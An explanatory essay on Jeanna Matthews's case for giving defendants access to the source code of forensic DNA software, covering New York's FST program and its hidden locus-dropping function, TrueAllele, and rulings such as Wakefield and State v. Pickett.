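# Jeanna Matthews on defendants' access to the source code of forensic software

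## The argument that defendants must be able to examine forensic software

Jeanna Matthews is a computer scientist at Clarkson University who works on computer security and the accountability of algorithms, including software that produces evidence in criminal trials. Matthews argues that defendants must be able to have their own experts examine this software, including its source code, and that a vendor's wish to protect trade secrets does not justify refusing them access.

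Stephanie LaCambra, Jeanna Matthews and Kit Walsh set out this position in *Opening the Black Box*, published in May 2018 in *The Champion*, the magazine of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. LaCambra and Walsh were lawyers at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation. The article is advocacy, and its readers were defence lawyers who needed to know what to request and on what grounds.

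Matthews also sat on the executive committee of the US public policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. In 2017 that council and its European counterpart issued a joint statement on algorithmic transparency and accountability, and Matthews co-wrote an article on the subject in the society's magazine. The statement's seven principles are awareness, access and redress, accountability, explanation, data provenance, auditability, and validation and testing. One obstacle to applying these general principles in court is that the program often belongs to a private company that keeps the program's workings secret.

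### How the software weighs a DNA mixture

Most of the dispute concerns DNA. A crime laboratory measures how many times certain short stretches of DNA repeat at some twenty fixed places, called loci, rather than reading the whole genome. Each person has two variants, or alleles, at a locus, one from each parent, and the laboratory's instrument draws them as peaks on a chart. If the sample holds plenty of DNA from one person, comparing its chart with a suspect's is fairly simple. But a swab from a shirt collar may hold traces of DNA from several people, some of it decayed. Then the peaks overlap, and a low one may be an allele or noise. Siems, Strandburg and Vincent (2022) point out in *Trade Secrecy and Innovation in Forensic Technology* that DNA evidence owes its reputation to clean samples, while results from mixtures depend much more on assumptions.

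Probabilistic genotyping software uses a statistical model to estimate how strongly a mixed or degraded DNA sample points to a given person. The Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics sells one such program, TrueAllele. DiFiore (2022) described how it works in *People v Wakefield*, a ruling of New York's highest court. An analyst loads the laboratory's data and sets parameters such as the number of contributors. The program then runs a Markov chain Monte Carlo search. It tries one combination of genotypes after another, moving at random but favouring those that explain the peaks in the data well, until it can assign a probability to each possible genotype. It compares the result with the suspect's DNA only after this search.

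The output is a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA data, if the person contributed) ÷ P(DNA data, if an unknown person contributed instead)

A ratio above 1 is evidence that the person contributed DNA, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. The calculation multiplies the ratios for each locus, so the total grows quickly. In the Wakefield murder case, TrueAllele calculated a ratio of 170 quintillion for DNA on the back of the victim's collar. The state laboratory's older method, which excludes low peaks, had produced a statistic of 1 in 1,088 for the same collar.

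Such numbers are easy to misread. They compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses, and do not give the probability that the suspect contributed. To get that probability, one has to multiply the ratio by the odds before the DNA evidence was considered. The court's opinion blurs this distinction when it reports how many times "more probable" it was that Wakefield was a contributor.

The figure also depends on the model. In *Innovation and Transparency for Reliable Forensic Software* (2022), Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, listed nine calculations on the DNA from one California case. They included about 5 billion for the program LRmix, about 25 quadrillion for STRmix and 1.62 quintillion for TrueAllele, some 300 million times the LRmix figure. Two versions of one program, LikeLTD, differed by a factor of more than a thousand. All nine pointed towards the defendant, so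 the choice of program changed only the strength of the evidence. With a poorer sample there would be less room for such differences.

Programmers write source code, the human-readable instructions, and other software turns it into the executable. The executable is the program that users run, and nobody can read its inner steps. LaCambra and colleagues compare reading the code to having the blueprints of a house instead of just walking through it. Running the executable shows only what it does with the samples somebody thought to try. Someone reading the source code, which defines what the program does with every sample, can find errors that no tester would have guessed at, such as a function in New York City's FST program that discarded data without notice.

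### What the defence should request

The article tells defence teams to request seven materials, and it lists source code last. Vendors guard source code most closely, and the other six can be a good place to start.

| Material | What it can reveal | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Executable program | Flaws that appear under systematic testing; settings that sway the result but rarely enter the case record | High price, or terms that restrict sales to law enforcement |
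| Design documentation | Errors in the premises of the method, as distinct from slips in carrying it out | The working program may differ from the documents |
| Test plans and results | Kinds of case or population that nobody tested; patterns in past errors | Developers have a stake in showing that the system works |
| Bug reports and fixes | How often errors occur, how the vendor responded, and whether a known error was present when the program produced the evidence | The vendor may keep no formal record |
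| Revision history | How the program changed, and whether another version would have given the same result | None listed |
| Training data, for systems that learn from examples | Built-in bias; whether the examples cover the case at hand | Private information about individuals |
| Source code | Each step of the program's working, and mistakes in it | Learned decisions do not appear in it; the version must match the one in the case |

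The table has a row on training data because a system can be wrong even when its code has no errors. The article describes an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from dogs. The wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so it had learned to detect snow, which nobody could have found in the source code.

LaCambra and colleagues argue that a vendor that does not keep some of these records is not following professional practice, and that this alone is a reason to doubt its product. According to the concurring opinion in the case that DiFiore decided, Perlin testified that TrueAllele had gone through 25 versions since 1999 and that the developers "made no effort to preserve" the earlier ones. Experts can no longer check whether those versions would have given the same answer.

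### The legal case for disclosure

The legal half of the article starts from due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A defendant has a right to review the prosecution's evidence, and state evidence codes typically require the prosecution to produce it by default. When the evidence is a program's output, the defence can do very little with the reported number alone. The steps that connect the sample to the accused are in the code, the assumptions and the test records, and LaCambra and colleagues conclude that the prosecution must produce those as well.

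They draw a separate argument from the Confrontation Clause, the Sixth Amendment right of an accused person "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that under this clause prosecutors could not prove that a powder was cocaine with analysts' sworn certificates alone, and had to make the analysts available for cross-examination. The article quotes the Court's remark that confrontation weeds out "not only the fraudulent analyst, but the incompetent one as well". A badly written program does the same damage as an incompetent analyst, so the purpose of the rule extends easily to software. It is less clear that the rule itself does, because the witnesses in *Melendez-Diaz* were people.

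Some courts order disclosure only after the defence has shown that the material matters to its case. LaCambra and colleagues reject any such condition. They argue that the state bears the burden of proof and may not shift it, so it may not make the accused justify access to the evidence. This makes practical sense, since an expert who has not seen the code can seldom say what is wrong with it. Legally, however, it looks like the weakest part of the argument. The rule against burden-shifting concerns proof of guilt, and a rule about who must justify a pretrial request does not obviously violate it. The article is also inconsistent on this point. A later heading requires disclosure of trade secrets when they are material to the defence, and its notes cite *Bridgestone*, a 1992 California decision that other courts read as placing the initial burden on whoever wants the secret.

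If the vendor or the prosecution still refuses, the article's only remedy is to exclude the result, so that the jury never hears it. The remedy is this severe because the vendor is usually not a party to the case and the prosecution may not have the code, as in Wakefield's trial. Exclusion makes the side that chose the software bear the consequences of the secrecy.

### Trade secrets and the vendor's reply

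LaCambra and colleagues answer the claim of trade secrecy by pointing to civil litigation. When software companies sue each other, judges routinely order them to disclose code under a protective order, which lets one side's lawyers and experts see confidential material but not spread it. The practice is so common that many federal district courts have adopted a model order for source code. In these cases, the people who receive the code work for a direct competitor, which has every reason to want the secret, and only money is at stake. In a criminal case, the defence expert has much less use for the secret, and the defendant may lose liberty or life. LaCambra and colleagues therefore call a higher barrier in criminal cases "backwards". They add that a judge should weigh the harm of disclosure under the protective order, not the harm of publication.

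They would prefer to go further, with even a protective order being a rare exception that the company has to justify, and police agencies favouring software with published code when they buy. The comparison with civil cases does not depend on either proposal.

Perlin argues that no one needs the source code, because the program's reliability can be tested by running it on samples from known contributors and checking whether it identifies them and excludes everyone else. Cybergenetics publishes its methods and lets defence experts test the program for free. By 2022 it counted 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed. Perlin calls demands for source code a "gambit" to keep sound evidence from juries and warns that losing trade secrets "can ruin companies", especially since software now has little patent protection.

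The argument from testing is strong, and the 2018 article underrates it. LaCambra and colleagues write that there is no objective truth against which to check these programs. That is true for a crime-scene sample, but a laboratory that mixes DNA from known donors knows who contributed, even if nobody knows the "true" likelihood ratio.

Still, such tests only validate the software, which means checking that its method gives sensible results on known samples. The software also needs verification, which means checking that the code carries out the method correctly. A program can pass all its makers' tests and still contain a programming error, called a "miscode" in the forensic field, that takes effect only in conditions they never tried. The article cites errors in STRmix that affected 60 of 4,500 cases in Queensland, Australia.

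Who does the testing also matters. In the talk *Opening the Black Box*, which shares the article's title, Matthews (2018) objected that developers test to show that a system works, not to find its bugs. Perlin's list partly supports this, since Perlin is an author of seven of the eight peer-reviewed studies.

The claim of commercial harm is harder to sustain. Perlin says in his own slides that Cybergenetics has given TrueAllele's code to defendants under "suitable" protective orders, so the dispute is more about the terms of disclosure than about whether to disclose at all. Siems and colleagues find the claim weak on economic grounds. Trade secrecy law exists to deter misappropriation, which does not include court-ordered disclosure, and to stop rivals from copying an innovation cheaply. Copying is a small danger in this market because laboratories want software that judges have already admitted,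 and each favourable ruling makes the next more likely. A newcomer with a copy of the code would still lack that record. Siems and colleagues also note that the buyers, police agencies and crime laboratories, gain directly from convictions and only indirectly from avoiding wrongful ones, so they cannot be relied on to demand scrutiny.

### Confrontation in the courts

A California appeal court had rejected much of this reasoning in *People v. Chubbs* in January 2015, three years before the article came out. Martell Chubbs faced trial for a 1977 murder, and the 1.62 quintillion figure came from his case. The trial judge ordered Cybergenetics to disclose its code with protective measures, but the Court of Appeal reversed the order. According to a summary by Midpage (2015), a legal research service, the court held that a defendant must make a particularised showing that the code is relevant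 and necessary, that Chubbs had not explained what it would add to the published method and validation studies, and that the Confrontation Clause does not authorise pretrial disclosure of privileged trade secrets. The court took the test for that showing from *Bridgestone*, the decision cited in the 2018 article. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind other California courts, but judges elsewhere have relied on it.

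John Wakefield's lawyers explicitly argued that the source code was the witness. In April 2022 DiFiore, writing for four of the seven judges on New York's Court of Appeals, accepted part of their argument. She agreed that the TrueAllele report was testimonial, and so the kind of statement the Confrontation Clause covers, because Cybergenetics had prepared it at the prosecution's request for use against Wakefield. But she rejected the claim that the code had made the statement, writing that it "is not an entity that can be cross-examined". Perlin could be cross-examined, and he had testified.

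The decision is narrower than it appears, because Wakefield's lawyers demanded the code under a discovery statute that did not cover it and never filed a motion showing a particular need. They also failed to preserve the more modest argument that they needed the code to question Perlin properly. The other three judges, in an opinion by Judge Rivera, thought the trial court was wrong to admit the TrueAllele results when no independent expert had reviewed the code. They upheld the conviction only because the remaining evidence was overwhelming. They wrote that it was still an open question whether a New York defendant may obtain proprietary code under a protective order.

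Most other courts have not gone even as far as the New York majority. In *Meaningful Machine Confrontation*, Welton (2024) found that, with few exceptions, they hold that machine output does not trigger the Confrontation Clause. They reason that a machine is not a "witness", that rules on authenticating evidence can deal with unreliable machines, and that nobody can cross-examine one. Welton thinks they are mistaken and proposes changing the law to treat source code as a form of confrontation, which Welton considers fitting for DNA-matching software but less so for programs that learn their rules from data.

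The Supreme Court could still settle the matter. Wakefield's lawyer, Hug (2022), asked the Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* whether the clause requires disclosure of the source code of genotyping software. Four years later, Coleman (2026) reported in *Human Confrontation* that the Court had yet to rule on automated statements of any kind.

Coleman's own theory helps Matthews less than one might expect, because it requires a human witness rather than access to code. It would treat some machine statements as testimonial, above all where police replace human analysts with machines, since otherwise automation would be a way around the right. Someone closely connected with the system would then have to testify, or the evidence would be excluded. For Coleman, producing the code is not enough, because the clause also protects the accused person's dignity in facing a human accuser, and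 because code may mean little to a defendant without technical training. By that standard, Wakefield arguably received what the clause requires when Perlin testified. Coleman does allow that courts might also grant access to code.

### Due process and the federal bill

Due process avoids most of these difficulties. The court has to decide whether a trial is fair when the defence cannot test evidence that may decide the case, and the code bears directly on that. It does not have to settle whether a program is a witness or its output a statement. The defence can also use the argument to request the code before trial, when an expert still has time to read it, rather than waiting for cross-examination, which was the problem in *Chubbs*. In New Jersey's *State v. Pickett*, the appeal court ordered disclosure for a pretrial hearing on whether the evidence was admissible.

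The due process argument is better than the confrontation argument, but it could still fail. Welton notes that courts resist extending due process to machine evidence for much the same reasons they resist extending confrontation rights to it. A judge who accepts the argument will probably still want to know why the code matters in the particular case, so anyone making it would have to drop the claim that the defence need not show this. The defence could still request the code with expert reasons and under a protective order, which neither *Chubbs* nor *Wakefield* rules out.

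Congress could remove the trade-secret obstacle by statute. Representative Mark Takano of California introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act in 2019, 2021 and February 2024. In 2024, the Office of Rep. Mark Takano (2024) said that the bill would prohibit the use of trade-secret privilege to keep such evidence from the defence. A news report on the website of the co-sponsor, Dwight Evans, says that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would also have to write testing standards for software used by federal law enforcement, and that the software would have to meet them. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing the bill, and the sponsors do not appear to have introduced it again. Even if it became law, the bill might not help most defendants. The 2021 text, as Siems and colleagues quote it, would have abolished the privilege for criminal proceedings "in the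 United States courts". That phrase ordinarily means the federal courts, and both Chubbs and Wakefield were defendants in state courts.

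## The hidden function in New York's FST program

Matthews's most detailed evidence comes from the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a program that no private vendor owned. Scientists at New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs the city's public DNA laboratory, designed FST, and software consultants wrote the code. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, the laboratory used it in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 until it moved to STRmix in 2017.

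FST is simpler than TrueAllele. Buckleton and Curran (2020), in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*, class it as "semi-continuous", meaning it considers which alleles appear in a sample but not how high their peaks are. The analyst enters the number of contributors. The program then applies preset rates for drop-out, where an allele that should appear is missing, and drop-in, where a stray allele appears. It calculates four likelihood ratios, one for each set of allele frequencies: Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic. The laboratory reports only the lowest, to guard against overstatement.

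### Five years without outside review

The DNA Subcommittee of New York's forensic science commission, which approves methods for the state's laboratories, voted unanimously for FST in 2010 without access to the source code. For more than five years the examiner's office refused to show the code to defence experts, even under a protective order, because it considered the program proprietary.

Defence lawyers first challenged FST without access to its source code. At a Brooklyn hearing from 2012 to 2014, their experts testified that the office had relied too heavily on pristine samples in its tests, and that FST wrongly assumed the same amount of missing or contaminated data in every mixture of a given size. Ranajit Chakraborty, who had voted for FST as a member of the subcommittee, testified that he would now vote against it. Judge Mark Dwyer excluded the FST results in November 2014. As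 of September 2017, he was the only state judge to have done so, according to Pacific Standard's *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*, a reprint of ProPublica's investigation.

Clinton Hughes, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, the city's main public defender, tried to get around the secrecy by rebuilding the program. His team wrote an open version, reQBT, from the office's description of its calculations. Torres, a Legal Aid colleague, recalled that reQBT matched FST on many of the office's validation samples but not on others. Without FST's code, the team could not tell which program was at fault.

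Defence lawyers finally obtained the code in a federal gun case. Police had found two handguns in the Bronx apartment where Kevin Johnson sometimes stayed, and FST gave ratios of 156 for the DNA on one and 66 million for the other. In mid-2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered the office to give Johnson's lawyers the source code under a protective order. ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports that she considered the code relevant at least to a Daubert hearing, at which a federal judge assesses whether a scientific method is reliable before trial. Nathaniel Adams, an engineer at a forensic consulting firm, reviewed the code for the defence and wrote that its correctness "should be seriously questioned".

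Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before the hearing, and Johnson pleaded guilty anyway, so Adams's criticisms were never tested at the hearing. In October 2017 Caproni granted ProPublica's motion to lift the protective order, as reported in ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. The office did not oppose the motion, and ProPublica published the code.

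### How the function worked

Adams had found a function called CheckFrequencyForRemoval. At each locus, it lists the alleles that appear in any of the laboratory's runs of the sample and adds up their frequencies in each of the four populations. If the sum reaches 97% in any one population, the program removes the locus from the whole calculation without notifying the user.

The function was probably a patch. FST went into use in April 2011, and the laboratory soon took it offline because it had produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is mathematically impossible. Craig O'Connor, an assistant director in the examiner's office, gave this account in testimony summarised in *State of New Jersey v. Daniel Rochat* (2022), a decision of the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues explain in their 2019 conference paper, *The Right To Confront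 Your Accusers*, that the allele frequencies at a locus sometimes added up to more than 100%, for instance because of the way FST handled minimum frequencies. That would leave a negative probability for every allele not in the sample, which may be how the impossible ratio arose. The office dropped any locus where the sum came close to 100%, rather than correcting the sums.

A locus like this usually provides little information. If the alleles in the sample make up 97% of those in a population, about 94% of people (0.97 × 0.97) have both of their alleles in the sample, so most innocent people would fit. The other 6% have at least one allele that the sample lacks, and for them the locus may be good evidence of innocence.

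Suppose three loci have ratios of 5, 4 and 0.1. Their product is 2, which the examiner's office called "limited support" for the claim that the suspect contributed. Its scale ran from limited (1 to 10) through moderate (10 to 100) and strong (100 to 1,000) to very strong. Without the third locus, the ratio is 20, or "moderate support". Dropping a locus can also favour the defendant. If the third ratio were 10, dropping it would lower the total from 200 to 20 and the label from strong to moderate.

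Matthews's project page at Clarkson University, *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*, calls this a "hidden function". Users and courts could not see it, but anyone with the code could read the programmers' description of it in a comment just above. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to disadvantage the defence. They blame a willingness to make "sloppy fixes" without considering the effect on defendants.

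Eugene Lien, a technical leader in the office's laboratory, said in a 2017 affidavit that the recoding "did not affect the methodology of the program" and so the office did not have to submit it to the state commission. The office told ProPublica that Adams's criticisms were stylistic. In December 2017, after reviewing the office's reply and more than 1,700 pages of documents, the DNA Subcommittee concluded that the laboratory had checked the new versions adequately and did not need to validate FST again.

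Lien's defence works only if "methodology" means the general statistical model. The office had told courts and journals that FST used all fifteen loci, but after the change it sometimes used fewer. An analyst who testified honestly about the published method could therefore be describing a different calculation from the one that produced the evidence.

### Running FST with and without the function

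Matthews and colleagues measured the function's effect. Their team included Adams, Hughes and Jessica Goldthwaite, another Legal Aid lawyer, so several members had already taken a side in the dispute. They made a copy of the published code with the function switched off, then ran both versions on the 439 two- and three-person mixtures that the office had prepared to validate FST. The function dropped data in 104 of them, or 23.7%.

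They then made 1,245 comparisons between the mixtures and the people who had contributed to them, and the verbal label changed in 36. To simulate innocent suspects, they chose 40 of the affected mixtures and compared each with 700 people who had not contributed, which made 28,000 comparisons. They concluded that the function "skewed results toward false inclusion" for people whose DNA was not in the sample.

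The tables in their appendix do not support this conclusion. These tables use the lowest of the four ratios, as the laboratory did in casework. The cells add up as follows:

| Effect of the function on the reported result | Contributors (1,245 comparisons) | Non-contributors (28,000 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Label moved towards inclusion | 12 | 43 |
| Label moved towards exclusion | 24 | 73 |
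| Result became an inclusion | 1 | 5 |
| Result stopped being an inclusion | 3 | 5 |
| Total inclusions, function off | 990 | 23 |
| Total inclusions, function on | 988 | 23 |

FST wrongly included a non-contributor 23 times both with and without the function. Five comparisons became false inclusions and five stopped being so, although the paper's text counts only four that stopped. In both groups, labels moved towards exclusion more often than towards inclusion. The paper notes that its false-inclusion rate, 0.08%, is higher than the 0.03% in the office's validation study. The rate was also 0.08% without the function, so the function did not cause the difference.

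The claim of a skew rests on a graph that plots all four ratios for each comparison, not just the one the laboratory would have reported. The graph and the tables could both be right. In 27,705 of the 28,000 comparisons, both versions gave very strong support for exclusion. A ratio that rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion moves up the graph but makes no difference to the defendant. In the tables, false inclusions labeled moderate or higher did rise from five to nine, which fits the paper's claim, but these numbers are too small to support a general conclusion about bias.

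The study shows that an undisclosed change altered reported results and sometimes turned an exclusion into an inclusion. The effect was concentrated where the evidence was weak. Of the 294 non-contributor comparisons in which at least one version gave a ratio between 0.001 and 1,000, about 39% changed label. Ratios in this range reach court. One of Johnson's was 156, and a judge convicted Mayer Herskovic of a gang assault in a case where the only physical evidence linking him to the attack was a ratio of 133.

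Nobody can work out from these figures how many of the 1,350 cases the function affected. The mixtures came from a laboratory, and the authors chose the 40 for the innocent-suspect test because the function had affected them. The version without the function isn't a standard of correctness either, because it imitates a program that the office had withdrawn for giving impossible answers.

The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021) nevertheless repeated the stronger claim, reporting that examination of the code revealed a serious flaw that tended to "overestimate the likelihood of guilt". The case for access to source code does not depend on this claim. Adams needed the code to find the function, and Matthews's team needed it to switch the function off and measure its effect on the validation samples, which they called "modest".

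### Who has a reason to look for bugs

Matthews and colleagues focus mainly on why the function went unnoticed for five years. With ordinary software, users complain about errors and may buy something else, so the developer has a reason to fix them. An error in forensic software harms the defendant, who did not choose the program and usually cannot see how it works. If a defendant says the result is wrong, it is easy to reply, "you are just complaining because you are guilty".

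FST's history fits the argument, except that the laboratory did find the negative ratio and took the program offline within weeks. It had a strong reason to act, because no analyst could have presented such a number in court. The patch then replaced the impossible numbers with believable ones, and a laboratory lacks that incentive when an error produces a believable number.

The 2019 paper proposes creating the missing incentive mainly through purchasing rules. Public laboratories would require, or at least favour, programs with open source code or the kinds of records that the 2018 article recommended defence lawyers request. Developers or third parties would pay "bug bounties", rewards to outsiders who find errors. Contracts could not forbid outside testing or the publication of its results. In their 2020 talk *Decoding Probabilistic Genotyping Software*, Matthews, Goldthwaite and Adams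 added that contracts should require vendors to preserve every version of a program, which would prevent the problem with TrueAllele that Perlin's testimony revealed.

These proposals suit commercial products, but they would have done little about FST, which the laboratory built itself. A purchasing rule also depends on the purchaser, whose interests, Matthews and colleagues say, can differ from the defendant's, so somebody above the laboratory would have to impose it. In New York, the state commission could have made access to the code a condition of approving FST in 2010.

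### Comparing three programs

In a follow-up paper, *When Trusted Black Boxes Don't Agree*, Matthews, Northup and colleagues (2020) looked for another way to reveal errors. They ran FST and two open-source programs that European laboratories use, LRmix and EuroForMix, on the office's validation mixtures. This gave roughly 1,200 results for contributors and 336,000 for non-contributors. On average, all three programs correctly favored inclusion for contributors and exclusion for non-contributors, but the strength of their results differed. For non-contributors, LRmix gave more exclusionary results than FST, and EuroForMix gave more inclusionary ones.

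Much of the disagreement between the programs came from their settings. The team used the F statistic, which compares the differences between programs with the variation within each one. F was above 8,000 when each program ran with its default settings, and below 100 when the team matched the other two to FST as closely as it could. The remaining differences were still statistically significant, but with so many results even small differences would be. They do not show that any program contains an error, because the programs use different models.

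The results for individual settings matter more to a defendant. In LRmix, changing the assumed drop-out rate could move the average result for true contributors from exclusion to inclusion. So could changing theta, a parameter that allows for how genetically similar the members of a population are. Members of a small or isolated community share more of their DNA, so a higher theta suits them, and it makes results more exclusionary. Matthews and colleagues warn that a value chosen for a more diverse population could falsely include members of such a community. Herskovic's lawyer planned a related argument for his appeal, that nobody had tested FST on a population as insular as the Hasidic Jews of Williamsburg. The 2020 study did not measure error rates in any such group, so the warning is a reasonable inference from how theta works.

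The office's verbal scale and one from a national working group on DNA methods put the same ratios into different categories, so a jury could hear the same evidence described differently depending on the scale used.

The paper recommends that laboratories regularly run several programs on real cases, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology set common definitions and file formats. It also recommends telling the court how the result would change if an uncertain setting were different. The experiments support this last proposal best, and a laboratory could adopt it without disclosing any source code.

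### FST in court after the disclosure

Judge Dwyer had excluded FST evidence before anyone outside the office read the program's code, and he excluded it again in two cases in October 2017. In 2019 he wrote that his conclusion about unresolved scientific debates "applies to FST evidence—still". Most judges had admitted FST evidence, and a federal appeals court found no abuse of discretion in one such decision. But in *People v. Williams* (2020), New York's highest court held that a trial judge was wrong to admit FST results without a Frye hearing, which examines whether scientists in the field generally accept a method. The court called it "an invitation to bias" that FST's only developer was also its only user.

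New Jersey's Appellate Division went further in January 2022, when it reversed Daniel Rochat's conviction for the murder of Barbara Vernieri. Investigators had swabbed a kitchen sink in a condominium that Rochat used, and the New York laboratory tested the samples. For one mixture, FST gave a ratio of 71.2 million in favour of Vernieri as a contributor. This counted against Rochat because it placed the victim's DNA in a condominium he used. The result for Rochat himself helped him, since the data were 575 times more probable if the second contributor was an unknown person than if he was.

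The Appellate Division held that the state had not clearly established general acceptance of FST. The office's own validation could not establish it, and the DNA Subcommittee's approval alone was not enough. The judges also found the testing method behind the sink samples inadmissible, and they ordered a new trial because the remaining evidence was not overwhelming.

They approvingly quoted the account of FST in *State v. Pickett*, including its statement that the dropped loci led the software to overestimate the likelihood of guilt. The tables in the 2019 paper do not support that statement, but their ruling on FST did not depend on it. Even with faultless code, the program would have had trouble passing the Frye test, because no other laboratory had adopted it.

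## State v. Pickett and the order to disclose TrueAllele's code

In Johnson's case, a federal judge had ordered a public laboratory to disclose the code of its own program. In *State v. Pickett*, the defendant sought the same disclosure from a private company, Cybergenetics. Matthews took part as a friend of the court, an outsider whom judges allow to advise them.

Just after 10 p.m. on 16 April 2017, two police officers in an unmarked car in Jersey City saw two men fire handguns into a group of people. One bullet killed a man and another wounded a ten-year-old girl sitting in a car. The officers gave chase and arrested Corey Pickett and Jonathan Ferrara a few blocks away. News 12's *Men accused in Jersey City double shooting that killed teen, injured girl* (2017) identified the dead man as Jimmy Gregory, 19, and reported that both suspects pleaded not guilty.

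Police found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route and a pistol along Ferrara's. According to the opinion of the Superior Court of NewJersey, Appellate Division, in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), traditional analysis showed Pickett as the main contributor to two samples from the mask. The swabs from the guns and a third sample from the mask were too poor for that method, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics. TrueAllele identified Pickett as a source of DNA on the revolver and the mask, and did not identify Ferrara in any sample. It therefore mainly added evidence linking Pickett to the revolver. The opinion does not give the likelihood ratios.

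No New Jersey court had yet ruled on TrueAllele, so the prosecution asked for a Frye hearing, and Perlin testified for two days in April 2019. Before cross-examination, Pickett's new lawyers, from the public defender's office, requested the source code of the version used in the case, along with its development records and bug reports. They supported the request with a 24-page declaration by Nathaniel Adams, who had reviewed FST's code. Perlin replied that the code was immaterial. He said it had about 170,000 lines and that a person reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years to read it.

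### The terms of access

Cybergenetics was willing to let a defence expert look at the code, and the two sides spent months arguing about the conditions.

| Issue | Cybergenetics and the prosecution | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A site the company chose, later the prosecutor's office, under supervision | A stand-alone computer that Cybergenetics would provide |
| Notes | By hand only, with no photographs or copies | Notes, plus excerpts and screenshots for the expert's report |
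| Running the code | No | Expert may "use necessary software" |
| Competitors | No expert with an interest in competing software | The same |
| Breach | Automatic $1,000,000 liability, even for negligence, and $3,000,000 of insurance | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breach |

Adams objected that he could not inspect the program rigorously without compiling and running it. He also said that a ban on email would stop him from consulting biologists and statisticians, and he doubted that any expert would accept the liability. The company dropped some conditions, including a demand that the expert hand over all notes, but kept the ones in the table.

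In the Superior Court of New Jersey's *Motion to Compel Opinion and Order* (2020), Judge Patrick Arre refused the defence request. He reasoned that TrueAllele, unlike some bullet-imaging software in a recent New Jersey case, had been thoroughly tested, and that the defence expert could view the code at the prosecutor's office. He did not consider whether anyone could review its 170,000 lines that way.

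### The arguments on appeal

Matthews filed a brief with Mats Heimdahl, a computer scientist who specialises in software engineering, and eight other experts joined their argument. According to the court, they argued that nobody could evaluate TrueAllele's reliability without "executable source code and related documentation". Developers can introduce errors when they define the problem, devise an algorithm, or turn the algorithm into code. None of the 36 validation studies had examined the code, and staff from Cybergenetics or law enforcement had taken part in 35 of them.

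They added that software is "non-continuous". A bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but a program that handles one sample correctly may take a different, faulty path through its code on a similar one. A few months earlier, in a declaration for another case, Heimdahl and Matthews (2020) had written that source code faults "are ubiquitous and difficult to detect".

Their examples included at least thirteen faults in STRmix, the hidden function in FST, and thousands of faults in breathalyzers. They also told the judges that courts in Massachusetts and New Jersey had thrown out more than 30,000 breath tests in a year. New Jersey prosecutors have since said it is "simply not true" that source-code faults were the reason.

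The state's Attorney General, also a friend of the court, replied that the Frye test requires general acceptance, not infallibility. The Attorney General argued that Perlin's testimony, the validation studies and the rulings of other courts were enough, and that the defence could raise any remaining doubts in cross-examination. If the judges thought access might be necessary, the Attorney General said, they should first send the case back so that Perlin and Adams could testify about it. But at oral argument the Attorney General's lawyer conceded that disclosure would not prejudice the prosecution, and said she objected to "unsupervised and unrestricted access".

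### The ruling of February 2021

On 3 February 2021 Judge Douglas Fasciale, writing for a panel of three, reversed Arre's decision. The panel held that when the prosecution's expert relies on novel probabilistic genotyping software, the defendant is entitled to its source code and development records, under a protective order, to challenge its reliability at a Frye hearing. The defendant must first show a "particularized need". To decide whether the defendant has done so, the trial judge considers:

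1. whether there is a rational basis for the order, including how far expert testimony supports it;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can protect the company's intellectual property;
4. anything else particular to the case.

The panel found that Pickett had met this burden. Adams had explained in detail what he needed and why, and the request listed the materials precisely. The judges compared the company's terms for protecting the code with the model order that the federal court for Northern California uses in patent cases. That order has no provision for financial liability and lets experts print parts of the code. Nobody had shown the judges a case with terms as rigid as the company's. They also used Perlin's estimate against him, reasoning that an expert who would need eight years to read the code could hardly review it by looking at a screen and taking handwritten notes.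 They left the details of the protective order to the trial judge.

Eighteen courts had already refused to order review of TrueAllele's code. The panel called this line of authority a "house of cards" because later courts had relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania decision, made when only two validation studies existed, both with Perlin as an author. The panel had to follow the reasoning in *State v. Chun* (2008), but not decisions from other states. In *Chun*, New Jersey's Supreme Court had ordered the maker of the Alcotest 7110 breathalyzer to disclose its code, and independent reviewers found significant errors.

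The panel's most consequential step was to count computer scientists among those whose acceptance matters under Frye. It agreed with Heimdahl and Matthews that TrueAllele belongs to computer science as well as forensic genetics, and that computer scientists cannot validate a program without examining its code. If that is right, studies by DNA laboratories cannot establish general acceptance on their own, however many there are.

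Nebraska's Supreme Court took a different view in *State v. Simmer* (2019), which Schwartz cited in the March 2021 *Brief and Appendix on Behalf of the Attorney General Amicus Curiae*. After considering similar testimony from Adams, that court held that TrueAllele did not need validation "from a software engineering perspective" to be reliable. The panel was therefore wrong to suggest that earlier courts had overlooked the issue, because at least one had considered the argument and rejected it.

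### How it differs from Matthews's position

The panel based its ruling on the right to a fair trial, as Matthews and her co-authors had urged in 2018, and cited their article on FST. They had argued that a defendant should not have to justify the request at all, but the panel required the defendant to justify it once the company has shown that the code is a trade secret.

Adams met the burden without having seen TrueAllele's code, so it is not a heavy one. The defendant in *Chubbs* had failed a similar test for lack of a good explanation, but Adams wrote 24 pages on why he needed the code and could point to FST. For a defence lawyer, the practical difference between the cases is the quality of the expert's declaration.

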